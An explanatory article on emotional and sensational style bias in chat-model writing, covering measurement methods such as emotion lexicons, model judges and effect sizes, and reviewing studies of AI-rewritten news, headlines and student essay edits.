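# Emotional and sensational style bias in text written by chat models

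## What emotional and sensational style bias is, and how it is measured

Every reply from a chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, has an emotional register, meaning the tone of its wording, which may be comforting, excited, outraged or flat. Emotional and sensational style bias is a habit of consistently departing in one direction from the register that the request, the source material or ordinary human practice would lead a reader to expect. People usually complain of too much feeling or drama, but by some measurements model text is cooler than human text. "Bias" is used here in the statistical sense of a consistent departure from a norm. A sad condolence letter is not biased, because sadness is expected there, and a tone can be biased even if nobody objects to it.

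Suppose a user asks why their dishwasher leaves a white film on the glasses. A plain answer might be: "The film is probably limescale from hard water. Refill the salt, add rinse aid and run an empty cycle with citric acid." Another might give the same advice like this: "Ugh, that's so frustrating, and you haven't done anything wrong! The silent culprit is hard water. Refill the salt, add rinse aid and run an empty cycle with citric acid. But there's one rinse-aid mistake almost everybody makes. Want to know what it is?"

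The longer answer adds sympathy for a frustration the user never mentioned and reassurance about a blame nobody had raised. Both are sentimental framing: wording that presents a subject through feeling where the request or source did not. "Silent culprit" is an attention-grabbing insertion, a phrase that is there to catch or hold attention and not to inform. The last two sentences form a teaser ending, a closing line that hints at withheld information so that the user will ask for it. (If the mistake is real, it belonged in the answer.)

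Warmth and sycophancy are related to these terms but distinct from them. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone that leads readers to infer good intentions. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The longer dishwasher answer is very warm but not sycophantic, since it gives the same advice as the shorter one. It would become sycophantic if the user wrongly blamed the brand of glasses and the model agreed.

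Journalism researchers were studying sensationalism long before anyone worked on chat models. Khawar and Boukes (2025), in *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)*, define it as news coverage that triggers audience reactions, such as attention and emotion, through specific production features. They separate sensational content, such as a murder or a flood, from sensational form, which is how the story is told. Form matters more for chat models because the user normally picks the topic. The ten features they look for include hyperbole, headlines phrased as questions, numbered lists, words in capitals, emojis, slang and strings of exclamation marks. Another is forward referencing, where a post opens with a phrase like "This is why" and readers have to follow a link to find out what "this" is. This creates a curiosity gap, as does the rinse-aid line above.

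Khawar and Boukes also concede that neither academics nor the industry agrees on what counts as sensationalism online, and their list of features only partly applies to chat models. A numbered list in a news tweet is used to attract readers, but in a chat answer it is mostly a layout convention, so simply counting features would overstate how sensational the answer is.

### Where a default style comes from

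Companies build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and in doing so it picks up nearly every register people write in, from obituaries to advertising. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. Preference training comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. (Sometimes another model, imitating human judgments, does the choosing.) In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

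1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the vote. The developer then adjusts the chat model until its answers score higher. Last comes the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation and that users generally don't see.

A model's default style is how it writes when nobody has asked for a particular style, and each stage of training and deployment affects it. Preference training is especially important because it rewards whatever wins raters' votes, even if the raters didn't notice it or wouldn't defend it afterwards, and there is evidence that emotional wording wins votes. The system prompt also matters because researchers often reach a model through its developer interface, where the company's own system prompt may be absent, so their results may not hold for the public app.

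### Valence and intensity

"More emotional" can refer to valence or intensity. Valence is how positive or negative a text's tone is. Intensity is how strong the emotion is, whether positive or negative.

Psychologists have long distinguished positivity, or valence, from arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) collects human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for about 55,000 English words and phrases, and treats the three as largely independent. Its instructions to raters gave an example for each combination of valence and arousal: "flower" is positive and calm, "party" positive and active, "murderer" negative and active, and "negligent" negative and inactive. A single scale from bad to good would miss these differences in arousal. Arousal isn't quite the same as intensity, though, since grief can be both overwhelming and very still.

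A rewrite that makes text more positive can make it either more or less emotional. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each word in *VADER*, a tool for judging the sentiment of social media posts, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). "Horrible" averaged −2.5, "okay" 0.9 and "great" 3.1. Suppose a model rewrites the sentence "The hotel was horrible". If it changes "horrible" to "okay", valence rises by 3.4 points, but intensity, taken as the distance from zero, falls from 2.5 to 0.9. If it changes "horrible" to "great", valence rises by 5.6 points and intensity rises to 3.1.

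Average valence can hide strong emotion. A review that calls the food great and the room horrible has a mean word score of 0.3, which looks close to neutral, although both judgments are strong. So readers can't tell from average valence alone whether a model has made a text more or less emotional.

### Compared with what

Emotion in a text is excessive only relative to some other text. The baseline is the human text used for comparison, and amplification means that an emotion appears more often or more strongly in the model's text than in the baseline. Studies use three baselines, which suit different questions.

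The most obvious baseline is the source text. When a model summarises or edits something, its output can be compared with the original, and a hopeful summary of a dry abstract has plainly changed the tone. But some change is a normal part of summarising and editing. A person who shortens a review will probably cut the neutral detail and keep the verdict, which raises the density of emotional words without any bias.

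One way to measure style bias is to compare a model's text with what a person would have written for the same task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision in response. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, so they could compare each model's edit with both the original and the student's revision. Few datasets include both a draft and its author's revision. The choice of person still matters, because a newspaper's copy editor would have revised the essays differently from the students.

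The remaining baseline is the mix of emotions in real texts of a given kind, for instance the share of angry posts among all posts about a strike. The phrase "beyond real-world prevalence" refers only to this baseline. The comparison requires a large batch of texts, because prevalence is a share of many texts and can't be measured in a single post. The result also depends heavily on whose texts are sampled. Khawar and Boukes found more sensational features in tweets from BuzzFeed and the Huffington Post than in tweets from USA Today and the L.A. Times. A model whose headlines fell somewhere in between would look restrained compared with the first two outlets and sensational compared with the last two.

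The same text can be judged differently depending on what it is compared with. If a model tones down a customer's furious letter of complaint, the result is less emotional than the original, may match what a tactful friend would have written, and could still be angrier than most business letters.

### Counting emotion, and miscounting it

The simplest tool is an emotion lexicon, a list of words labelled with emotions. A program looks up each word of a text and reports, for example, that 3% of the words are associated with joy. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, one of the best known, now covers about 14,000 words. *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013) describes how online workers linked words with anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program popular with psychologists, gives the percentage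 of words in each of many categories, including positive and negative emotion. It ignores how strong the words are. Hutto and Gilbert point out that it would give "exceptional" food and "okay" food the same score, because each phrase contains one positive word. VADER uses ratings of each word's strength and five rules for how grammar and punctuation emphasise a feeling.

All of these tools record associations between words and emotions. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* (Mohammad, 2020) gives the example of "party", which is associated with joy but doesn't mean joy. Dry analytical prose is full of such words. Abdulhai and colleagues print a model edit which includes the claim that the "benefits of adopting self-driving technology outweigh its risks". A lexicon can count "benefits" as positive and "risks" as fearful, although the sentence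 expresses neither pleasure nor fear. Words with several senses cause more errors. "Catch", for example, is negative when it describes a contract but neutral on a fishing boat. Lexicons can also miss emotion that a sentence does express. "You haven't done anything wrong" is comforting, but the only word in it that a lexicon is likely to count is "wrong".

*Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (2020) compared LIWC 2015, an older version of the program, with trained human coders on about 166,000 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. LIWC marked 6.1% of the words as emotional, and the coders marked 1.8%. The program caught 90% of the words the coders had chosen, but the coders agreed with only 27% of the words it flagged. It overcounted positive emotion (4.1% against the coders' 0.9%) more than negative emotion (1.9% against 0.9%),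 which is a reason to be more suspicious of findings that rest on LIWC's positive words. Part of the gap comes from the coding rules, since the coders marked the word that best captured the emotion in a sentence and not every word that contributed. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, checked a newer version by hand on posts from only eight users and found that barely half of the codings were right for some categories.

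*Easy Doesn't Do It* ran five off-the-shelf sentiment tools on economic news and found little overlap between them and widely different readings of the news's tone. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about the same model because they had picked different word lists.

Lexicons are still useful because their errors tend to average out over many texts. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) cites work in which simple word counts, averaged over hundreds of texts at a time, correlated above 0.95 with the true rise and fall of emotion. The guide advises using at least 100 texts, checking the most frequent words by hand, and drawing no conclusions about a single utterance. It also recommends writing that the use of anger words grew by 20%, rather than that anger did. I'd add the caution, which the guide's example doesn't cover, that tracking a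 trend works because the errors stay much the same from one day to the next.

Comparing people with models gives no such guarantee, because a model that writes more formally than people will also use words like "risk" and "benefit" more often.

Another method is to train a classifier. Researchers label thousands of texts by emotion, and a program learns which patterns go with which label. It can pick up context that a word list misses. According to Hutto and Gilbert, such programs need a lot of labelled text and handle badly whatever that text didn't contain, and it is hard to see why they assign a given label. A classifier trained on people's tweets may mislabel a chat model's tidy paragraphs.

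Many recent studies use a chat model to measure this bias, a method called model as judge. It is quick, and it can detect comfort or a teaser ending that contains no emotional word, but its accuracy is uneven. Earlier evaluations reviewed in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found models good at simple sentiment, weaker on complex feelings, and inclined towards negative emotions. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three people and three open-weight models judged the emotion of the same passages, and the two majority votes matched 58.1% of the time. The people agreed among themselves only slightly more often, but they counted as agreeing only when they were unanimous. Because that is a stricter test, the comparison makes the models look better than it should. Models also tend to agree with one another more than people do, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*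 (2025) warns that this can hide real disagreement among human readers. A judge that went through the same kind of preference training as the model that wrote the text may also mistake that model's warmth for a normal tone.

Researchers still check every other measure against human readers, who are slow, expensive and often disagree. In the cancer study, after considerable training, the two main coders reached an agreement of 0.80 and a second pair reached 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement was lowest for attitudes that a text implies without stating. Much of what chat models add is implied in this way. The paper recommends validating a model's annotations again for every new task.

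### Two numbers for the size of a difference

Once each text has a score, a common way to express the gap between two groups of texts is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of the model texts − mean of the human texts) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much texts within each group typically vary. With n₁ and n₂ texts and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

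If positive words make up 6% of the average model answer and 5% of the average human one, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in both groups, Cohen's d is 0.5. This is conventionally considered a medium effect (0.2 is small, 0.8 large). The difference amounts to three extra positive words in a 300-word answer. If the percentages follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen model answer would have a higher share of positive words than a randomly chosen human one about 64% of the time.

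A large d can reflect more uniform answers as well as more emotional ones, because d depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between the averages. If the standard deviation of the model's answers fell to 1 point and the groups were of equal size, d would rise to about 0.63 even though the model used no more positive words than before.

For counts of texts, the amplification ratio is easier to read:

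amplification ratio = share of model texts with the emotion / share of baseline texts with the emotion

If people write 200 angry posts per 1,000 and a model writes 320, the model-to-human ratio is 320 / 200 = 1.6. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the model expresses the emotion less often than people do. Ratios exaggerate differences when an emotion is rare. For example, going from 2 posts per 1,000 to 6 gives a ratio of 3, although the difference is only four posts per 1,000. The underlying shares should therefore appear next to the ratio.

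Measurement errors can shrink or inflate the ratio. If a lexicon wrongly flags another 100 posts per 1,000 as angry in both groups, the counts rise to 300 for people and 420 for the model, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. If people and the model instead write angry posts at the same rate, 200 per 1,000, but the model's more formal vocabulary causes 180 false alarms compared with 100 for people, the counts are 300 for people and 380 for the model. The ratio is then 1.27, although the true rates are equal.

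## Local news rewritten by eleven models

News is a good place to look for a model's default style because reporters usually try to keep their own feelings out of a story. The public also already reads model-written text in the news. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, ran three AI-text detectors on more than 40,000 articles and found a substantial rise in AI-written text in recent years, especially in local and college news. Models often wrote a story's introduction, while journalists usually wrote the conclusion. According to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, University of Maryland researchers found some AI-written text in more than 9% of the news in US newspapers. These results are rough because detectors make mistakes.

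*LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing* (Mazzone, Harlan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the tone of local news changes when models rewrite it. Eleven models rewrote the headlines and articles of 3,623 pieces that Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, a nonprofit newsroom, published between 2011 and 2023. This produced 39,853 rewrites, one per model for each piece. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so hardly any of the originals can contain chat-model text.

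The rewrites expressed more emotion than the originals. Cohen's d was 0.33 for headlines and 0.83 for article text.

### How large the effects are

By the usual convention, the effect is large for articles (0.83) and small to medium for headlines (0.33). If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average rewritten article is more emotional than about 80% of the original articles, and the average rewritten headline is more emotional than about 63% of the original headlines. A randomly chosen rewritten article would be more emotional than a randomly chosen original about 72% of the time. For headlines the figure is 59%, compared with 50% if rewriting made no difference.

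Those percentages compare a rewrite with any original, but an editor cares about what happens to the story in hand. A sad story probably stays fairly sad when a model rewrites it, so the two scores will be correlated. With a correlation of ρ,

share of rewrites more emotional than their own originals = Φ(d / √(2(1 − ρ)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no correlation, this gives the same 72% for article text. A correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 80%, and one of 0.8 to about 90%. So an effect that looks moderate across a whole archive can still mean that nearly every story has shifted a little in the same direction.

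The headlines in Milwaukee may well have changed as much as the articles beneath them, despite their smaller d, because short texts give noisier scores and noise shrinks d. Suppose the score is the percentage of emotional words, as in LIWC, and that 5% of the words in a typical text are emotional. In ten-word headlines, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, because most headlines contain no emotional words and a single one raises the score to 10%. In 400-word articles, chance produces only about 1.1 points. If a model added one percentage point of emotional words everywhere, d would be about 0.15 for headlines and 0.9 for articles. Real articles also differ in subject, which narrows this gap.

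Mazzone and colleagues treat the added emotion as an improvement. They report that it did not seem to compromise analytical thinking, and that some models even improved the analytical depth of the reporting. These claims may rest on the LIWC score called "Analytical thinking", which rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs and adverbs. If so, "maintaining analytical depth" means that the rewrites kept the formal, noun-heavy grammar of a news report. The score does not measure content, so a rewrite could leave the key figure out of a budget story and still score well.

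If the emotion score came from a lexicon, formal wording could also explain some of the rise, such as when a model changes "help with the rent" to "vital support with housing costs".

### What the rewrites might owe to the request

Mazzone and colleagues describe the task only as rewriting, but models respond strongly to hints about tone, so the rise may partly reflect other instructions in the prompt rather than the models' default style. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), a model steered towards engagement wrote more dramatic headlines unless the researchers also steered it away from clickbait. If the prompt asked for the Milwaukee stories to be lively or accessible, that request would account for some of the 0.83. Rerunning the same articles with an instruction to keep the original tone would show how much.

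The rise was consistent across models, so a quirk of one company's product is unlikely to explain it. The prompt still could, because a prompt that invites emotion would push all 11 models the same way. An average can also hide large differences between models. In academic prose, *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* found that 88.6% of a human baseline was neutral, compared with 65.5% of GPT-4o's text and 84.1% of GPT-5 Mini's. Most of the extra emotion was approval, at 8.3% for people, 31.7% for GPT-4o and 16.3% for GPT-5 Mini. News may differ, but a newsroom choosing a model would want separate figures for each one.

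Which emotions rose also matters. A single score for emotional expression can go up whether a model makes a story about evictions more hopeful or more frightening, and an editor would have to correct those changes in opposite directions.

### Would a person have done the same?

The Milwaukee comparison sets a story against its rewrite, so it can't show what a human editor would have done with the same assignment. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) comes closer, because it uses BBC articles that each come with a one-sentence summary written by a person. It examines 15,499 summaries of such articles by 27 models for framing, which it defines as presenting a story through an identifiable interpretive lens. Emotional wording is one way to frame a story. A sentence can also do it in a flat tone, by assigning blame or leaving out facts that point the other way.

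One of the paper's examples does involve drama. The human summary reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The word "scandal" is sentimental framing, and "that contain animals" is useless as an explanation because all meat comes from animals.

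To label so many summaries, the researchers had three OpenAI models vote on whether each was framed. Experts then labelled 320 of the model-written summaries by hand. Of the summaries that the jury called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%, and they also found framing in 16.3% of those that the jury had passed as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the jury calls a share p of a model's summaries framed, then

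estimated framing rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

A model with 60% of its summaries marked as framed would therefore get an estimated rate of 53%.

That is about the rate for human summaries of political news. For health and science, the human rate was 31%. So by this definition, BBC journalists are not a neutral baseline either. Larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, often exceeded the human rates. Nearly all of them did in politics, and many did in health and science, where readers probably expect neutrality most. Models also overstate findings, which is a separate problem from framing them. Smaller and older models often fell below the human rates, but partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

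The excess is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, whereas the human summaries were single sentences, and a longer text has more room for an evaluative phrase. Length explained only about 4% of the variation in framing, but it could still affect a comparison with much shorter human texts. The correction would also skew the comparison if the jury makes different mistakes on human prose, because the experts checked the jury only on model-written summaries. All 27 systems date from 2024 or earlier.

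The most useful result for explaining the habit is that models trained further on the BBC summaries framed less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Summarizing a story in a line or two evidently doesn't require that much interpretation. Much of it is style, which a model can change after seeing enough examples of a newsroom's writing.

### Headlines, and an older result in the other direction

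Bias in headlines also varies by genre. In *Analysis of Deviation in AI-Generated Headlines Across News Genres* (2026), qwen-max wrote headlines for technology, finance, entertainment and society news. Emotional bias was most prominent in entertainment, while factual bias was most significant in finance. The study used only one model, so the ranking may not hold for others. Still, the differences suggest that a result from neighbourhood reporting shouldn't be generalised to all news.

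Models sometimes write plainer headlines than people do. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) includes a test with about 30,000 pairs of articles and headlines, and two professional journalists reviewed a small sample of the models' headlines. The models tended to pack in details, whereas editors usually pick the one aspect of a story most likely to attract readers. By that standard, the models were worse than the professionals at catching attention. They also tended to put a key phrase before a colon, as in a headline that began with the Moon shrinking and then listed the dangers to future missions.

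An earlier comparison found slightly less emotion in model text than in human news. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, collected 13,371 New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They gave each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph to six models, which continued the text. A classifier labeled each human and model paragraph with either one emotion or "neutral".

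Of the human paragraphs, 48% were labelled emotional, compared with 43% to 46% of the models'. Fear was the label for 10.8% of the human paragraphs and 8.3% to 9.3% of the models', which gives amplification ratios (the models' share divided by the human share) of 0.77 to 0.86. Joy was the label for 8.3% of the human paragraphs and 8.5% to 9.8% of the models', for ratios of 1.03 to 1.18. The models' paragraphs were also labelled with disgust less often and with sadness somewhat more often. These differences are modest, and they measure how often each emotion appeared, not how strong it was.

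The six models were base models, which had gone through pretraining but not instruction tuning or preference training. Comparing them with the Milwaukee result doesn't show that the later stages of training add the emotion, because the tasks are too different. A Milwaukee rewrite started from a complete article, but these models had to invent a story from its headline, and a model that isn't given the grim details of an event can't put them in its opening paragraph. About a quarter of the Times material also consisted of reviews, editorials, obituaries and similar pieces, where human writers have more freedom to be emotional. The study does show that a brighter tone can appear without any preference training.

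### Headlines that were supposed to be fake

Some of the most worrying findings about model-written news come from studies that prompted models to write alarming news. *From Generation to Detection* compared five sets of fake headlines written by models on request, about 22,000 in each, with an equally large set of real ones. The fake headlines were more toxic, negative and subjective, and used more of the language of authority.

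At least part of this reflects the request. A person asked to invent fake news would also use outrage, because people expect fake news to sound that way. The comparison changes both the writer (from human to model) and the assignment (from real news to fake), so it can't show how much each contributed. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) acknowledges a similar mismatch in its comparison of general news with headlines that a model was asked to make negative.

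A fairer test compares misinformation written by humans and by models on the same subject. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues describe one by Zhou and colleagues, who collected human-written misinformation about COVID-19 and used it to prompt GPT-3 for more. GPT-3's versions tended to be more emotionally charged and use more eye-catching language. This is better evidence of amplification, although GPT-3 is now a very old model.

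Tone was also a weak clue to whether any single headline was fake, because a difference that is obvious across 22,000 headlines can be almost invisible in one. *From Generation to Detection* tested how well GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini could spot the fakes. Given hints about the fakes' typical wording, both reached only around 70% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms.

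### What an emotional rewrite does to readers

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when a model makes a news story more emotional in *When AI Rewrites the News*. They used ChatGPT and Grok to produce four versions of an article about emergency managers who doubted that they could count on FEMA, the US disaster agency. Two versions were neutral in tone and two were extreme, and each pair contained a balanced version and a one-sided one. The prompts for the extreme versions asked for emotionally intense or charged language, so the experiment measures the effect of that tone, not how often models adopt it unasked.

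Each version went to 45 American readers whom the researchers had recruited online, 180 in all. Another 45 read the original. At this stage, nobody knew that a model had been involved. These were the average ratings, with emotions on a scale from 1 to 5 and the other two from 1 to 7:

| Version | Disgust | Anxiety | Anger | Perceived bias | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.62 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
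| Neutral, balanced | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.02 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.24 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Extreme, balanced | 3.36 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 3.36 | 3.53 | 3.18 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

Readers felt significantly more disgust after both extreme versions than after the original, and significantly more anxiety after the one-sided version. Anger also rose, but that could be chance. Surprise fell significantly in the extreme one-sided version, from 3.73 to 3.02, but not in the balanced one. These effects were modest, with the version people read accounting for about 4% to 6% of the variation in their disgust, anxiety and surprise.

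Trust ratings differed little between versions. They were slightly higher for the extreme versions than for the original, but none of the differences was significant. Perceived bias did vary with the version, and readers rated the extreme balanced article as the most biased, but no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's abstract says that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness, but the detailed results don't support this. If the detailed results are right, they are more worrying than the abstract, because they suggest that a model can make a story more upsetting without making readers more suspicious of it.

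However, the participants may not have read closely. On average they rated even the original article as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy. They also gave the neutral and extreme versions similar ratings on a later set of questions, which included whether the language was emotionally charged. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 written comments, some because a chatbot had apparently written them. Careless answers would tend to hide real differences, so the flat trust ratings are weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. The study also used only one article on one topic, which isn't enough to settle the question.

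After the first round, Khatiwada and colleagues told readers of the four rewritten versions that a model had modified the article, showed them the original, and asked for new ratings. Average trust fell by a small but significant amount, about a quarter of a point, although the paper's abstract reports a modest improvement. Because readers learned about the model and saw the original at the same stage, the drop could come from a dislike of AI in journalism or from noticing what the rewrite had changed.

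## Student essays edited by three models

Unlike the Milwaukee researchers, Abdulhai and colleagues could compare the models' edits with human ones, because the 86 students had also revised their own essays after reading an expert's comments. The students argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a local newspaper opinion piece, so readers would expect some emotion.

The researchers gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all among their companies' smaller, cheaper models. The Claude model is labeled Claude 3.5 Haiku in the paper's charts but Claude Haiku 4.5 in its sample essays, so it is unclear which version produced the Claude results. Each model edited the essays under five instructions, with and without the expert's comments.

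| Type of edit | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Expand on the draft's ideas with more detail and depth |

The label "minimal" is misleading. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt asks for a rewrite, and a person given that request would probably change a lot too. The researchers measured how much each edit changed an essay's mix of words, where 0 means the same words in the same proportions. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The models' minimal edits made with the expert's comments averaged 0.57 to 0.62, more than the 0.48 for Claude Haiku's general edits. So the minimal edits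 can't show whether a model would leave the tone alone if told to.

### How much the emotional vocabulary grew

Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words with the NRC Emotion Lexicon. When the students revised their own essays, the density of words in each emotion category typically changed by less than 5%. The models' general edits raised positive words by 37–54%, words associated with trust by 17–53%, and negative words by 24–38%.

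The paper's introduction refers to "roughly doubling" both positive and negative sentiment, a rise of about 100%, but the measured rises are closer to a half for positive words and a third for negative ones. A typical first draft had about 520 words. If 5% of them were positive, the draft had 26 positive words, and a model's version of the same length would have 36 to 40.

The students' tone held steady even though they revised their essays. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), which used the same essays, gives average lengths of 3,128 characters for the first drafts and 3,464 for the second, an increase of about 11%. The new text had roughly the same emotional density as the old.

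Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the change as a shift towards optimism, but their numbers support this only weakly because negative words increased too. If positive words rose by 37% and negative words by 38%, the ratio of positive to negative words barely changed. At the other extreme, a 54% rise in positive words and a 24% rise in negative words would increase the ratio by about 24%. The clearer finding is that the edits contained more emotional words of both kinds. This looks more like a rise in intensity than a change in valence, provided that the words really express emotion.

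The general edits departed even further from the drafts in every category when the models didn't have the expert's comments. This may be because comments give a model specific tasks, such as supplying evidence for a claim, while a bare request to revise leaves the style up to the model. If so, the edits made without comments better reflect the models' default style. Claude Haiku changed the emotional vocabulary less than the other models when it had the comments.

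The rise also appeared in the minimal edits, even with comments. Abdulhai and colleagues call this surprising on their project page, but it is less surprising given that the prompt asked for a rewrite.

### A car crash, six ways

One student's draft begins with a roommate's twenty-first birthday. Friends on their way to the celebration "swerved on a windy and slippery road into a tree" and were badly hurt. The draft then moves straight to factors that affect driving, such as tiredness, distraction and alcohol. When revising, the student left the account of the crash unchanged and added paragraphs on inattention and lost jobs to strengthen the argument.

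GPT-5 mini's minimal edit adds "That accident has haunted me" after the crash. Neither the draft nor the prompt mentioned being haunted, so the edit introduces both sentimental framing and an unsupported claim about the student's life. The expert may have asked for a clearer link between the crash and the argument, but a sentence could have made that link without describing the student's feelings.

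The expansion edit went further by having the student say, "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", and then recall the laughter and the rush. The friends in the car were driving to meet the student, who wasn't on the trip.

The completion edit adds that the accident "has stayed with me", and the general edit adds a thought about how many lives safer driving could save. Only the grammar edit adds no reaction to the crash. This is a single essay, but it suggests that models invent less feeling when the task is narrowly defined.

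Even when prompted to fix grammar, a model could change an essay's meaning. Another student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to its opposite, that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. It also removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer even though the reasoning no longer supported it.

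### More formal and more emotional at once

The general edits cut pronouns by 40–60% and raised adjectives by 57–90%. The edited essays also scored higher on LIWC's "Analytical thinking" scale, which tracks formal grammar. A single change of style can make text less personal, more analytical and more emotional at once.

In an invented example, a student writes, "I'd be scared to let my kids ride in one," and a model changes this to "Autonomous vehicles pose serious safety risks to vulnerable passengers." The student's sentence expresses fear, but probably only one of its words, "scared", would be in an emotion lexicon. The model's version expresses hardly any fear, although the lexicon might include "serious", "risks" and "vulnerable". The model has also removed the parent and the children, along with the pronouns that referred to them, and added nouns and adjectives that raise both the formality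 and the emotion count.

Deleting small words also raises emotional density by itself. Suppose that 5 words in every 100 are positive and 20 are pronouns or determiners (such as "the" and "this"). If an edit deletes half of those 20 without replacing them, 5 of the remaining 90 words are positive, so the density rises from 5% to 5.6%, an increase of 11%. This could explain part of the increase in the models' edits, but not most of it.

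Much of the measured increase is therefore probably argumentative vocabulary, especially since any formal debate about self-driving cars needs words for danger and safety.

But formality can't be the whole explanation, because people can write formally without sounding enthusiastic. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* contrasts human academic writers, who hedge with words like "may" and "might" and keep their claims narrow, with GPT-4o, which approves emphatically. In one formally worded sentence, GPT-4o enthusiastically praises a combination of research methods for "empowering us to address the pressing environmental and engineering challenges of our time". The added feeling is also real in the example of the haunted student, where a lexicon might register only one extra word.

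The lexicon can't separate these two sources of the increase. Readers could separate them by rating the emotion in each pair of edits without knowing who wrote which. A comparison with human opinion pieces in an equally formal style would also help. Abdulhai and colleagues report neither test, so the 37–54% is best read as an increase in positive vocabulary, an unknown share of which expresses positive feeling.

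There is better evidence for the loss of personal voice, because writers noticed it themselves. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. People who had the model generate much of their text produced essays with about 50% fewer pronouns than people without it. These heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. They were about as satisfied with them as everybody else, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the change.

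### The same essays in CLEAR

Huber and Niklaus found no such rise in positive tone. They asked several models to improve all three drafts of each of the 86 essays, along with 402 other student essays and 89 very short arguments. They analysed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 most closely. A sentiment classifier gave each English text a polarity score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from 0.132 in the originals to 0.114 in the rewrites, and they conclude that the model tends to make texts more neutral in tone.

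The drop is tiny, at less than 1% of the length of the scale. The paper also reports changes as percentages of the original score:

shift = (polarity after − polarity before) / |polarity before| × 100

An essay that goes from 0.20 to 0.17 has a shift of −15%. One that goes from −0.00004 to 0.20 has only changed from neutral to mildly positive, but its shift is about +500,000% because the change is divided by a number close to zero.

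The mean polarity shift for Llama 3.1 was +628.55%, while the median was −14.59%. Huber and Niklaus mention one student essay whose original polarity was almost zero. The mean change in its collection of 402 essays was −1,158% with that essay and about −11% without it. The essay's own change must therefore have been roughly 460,000% in size, enough to contribute more than 600 of the 628 percentage points in the overall mean. (The −1,158% probably has the opposite sign from the overall mean because that calculation divided by the original score, which was slightly below zero, and not by its absolute value.) One such essay hardly affects the median, so the median describes a typical rewrite far better.

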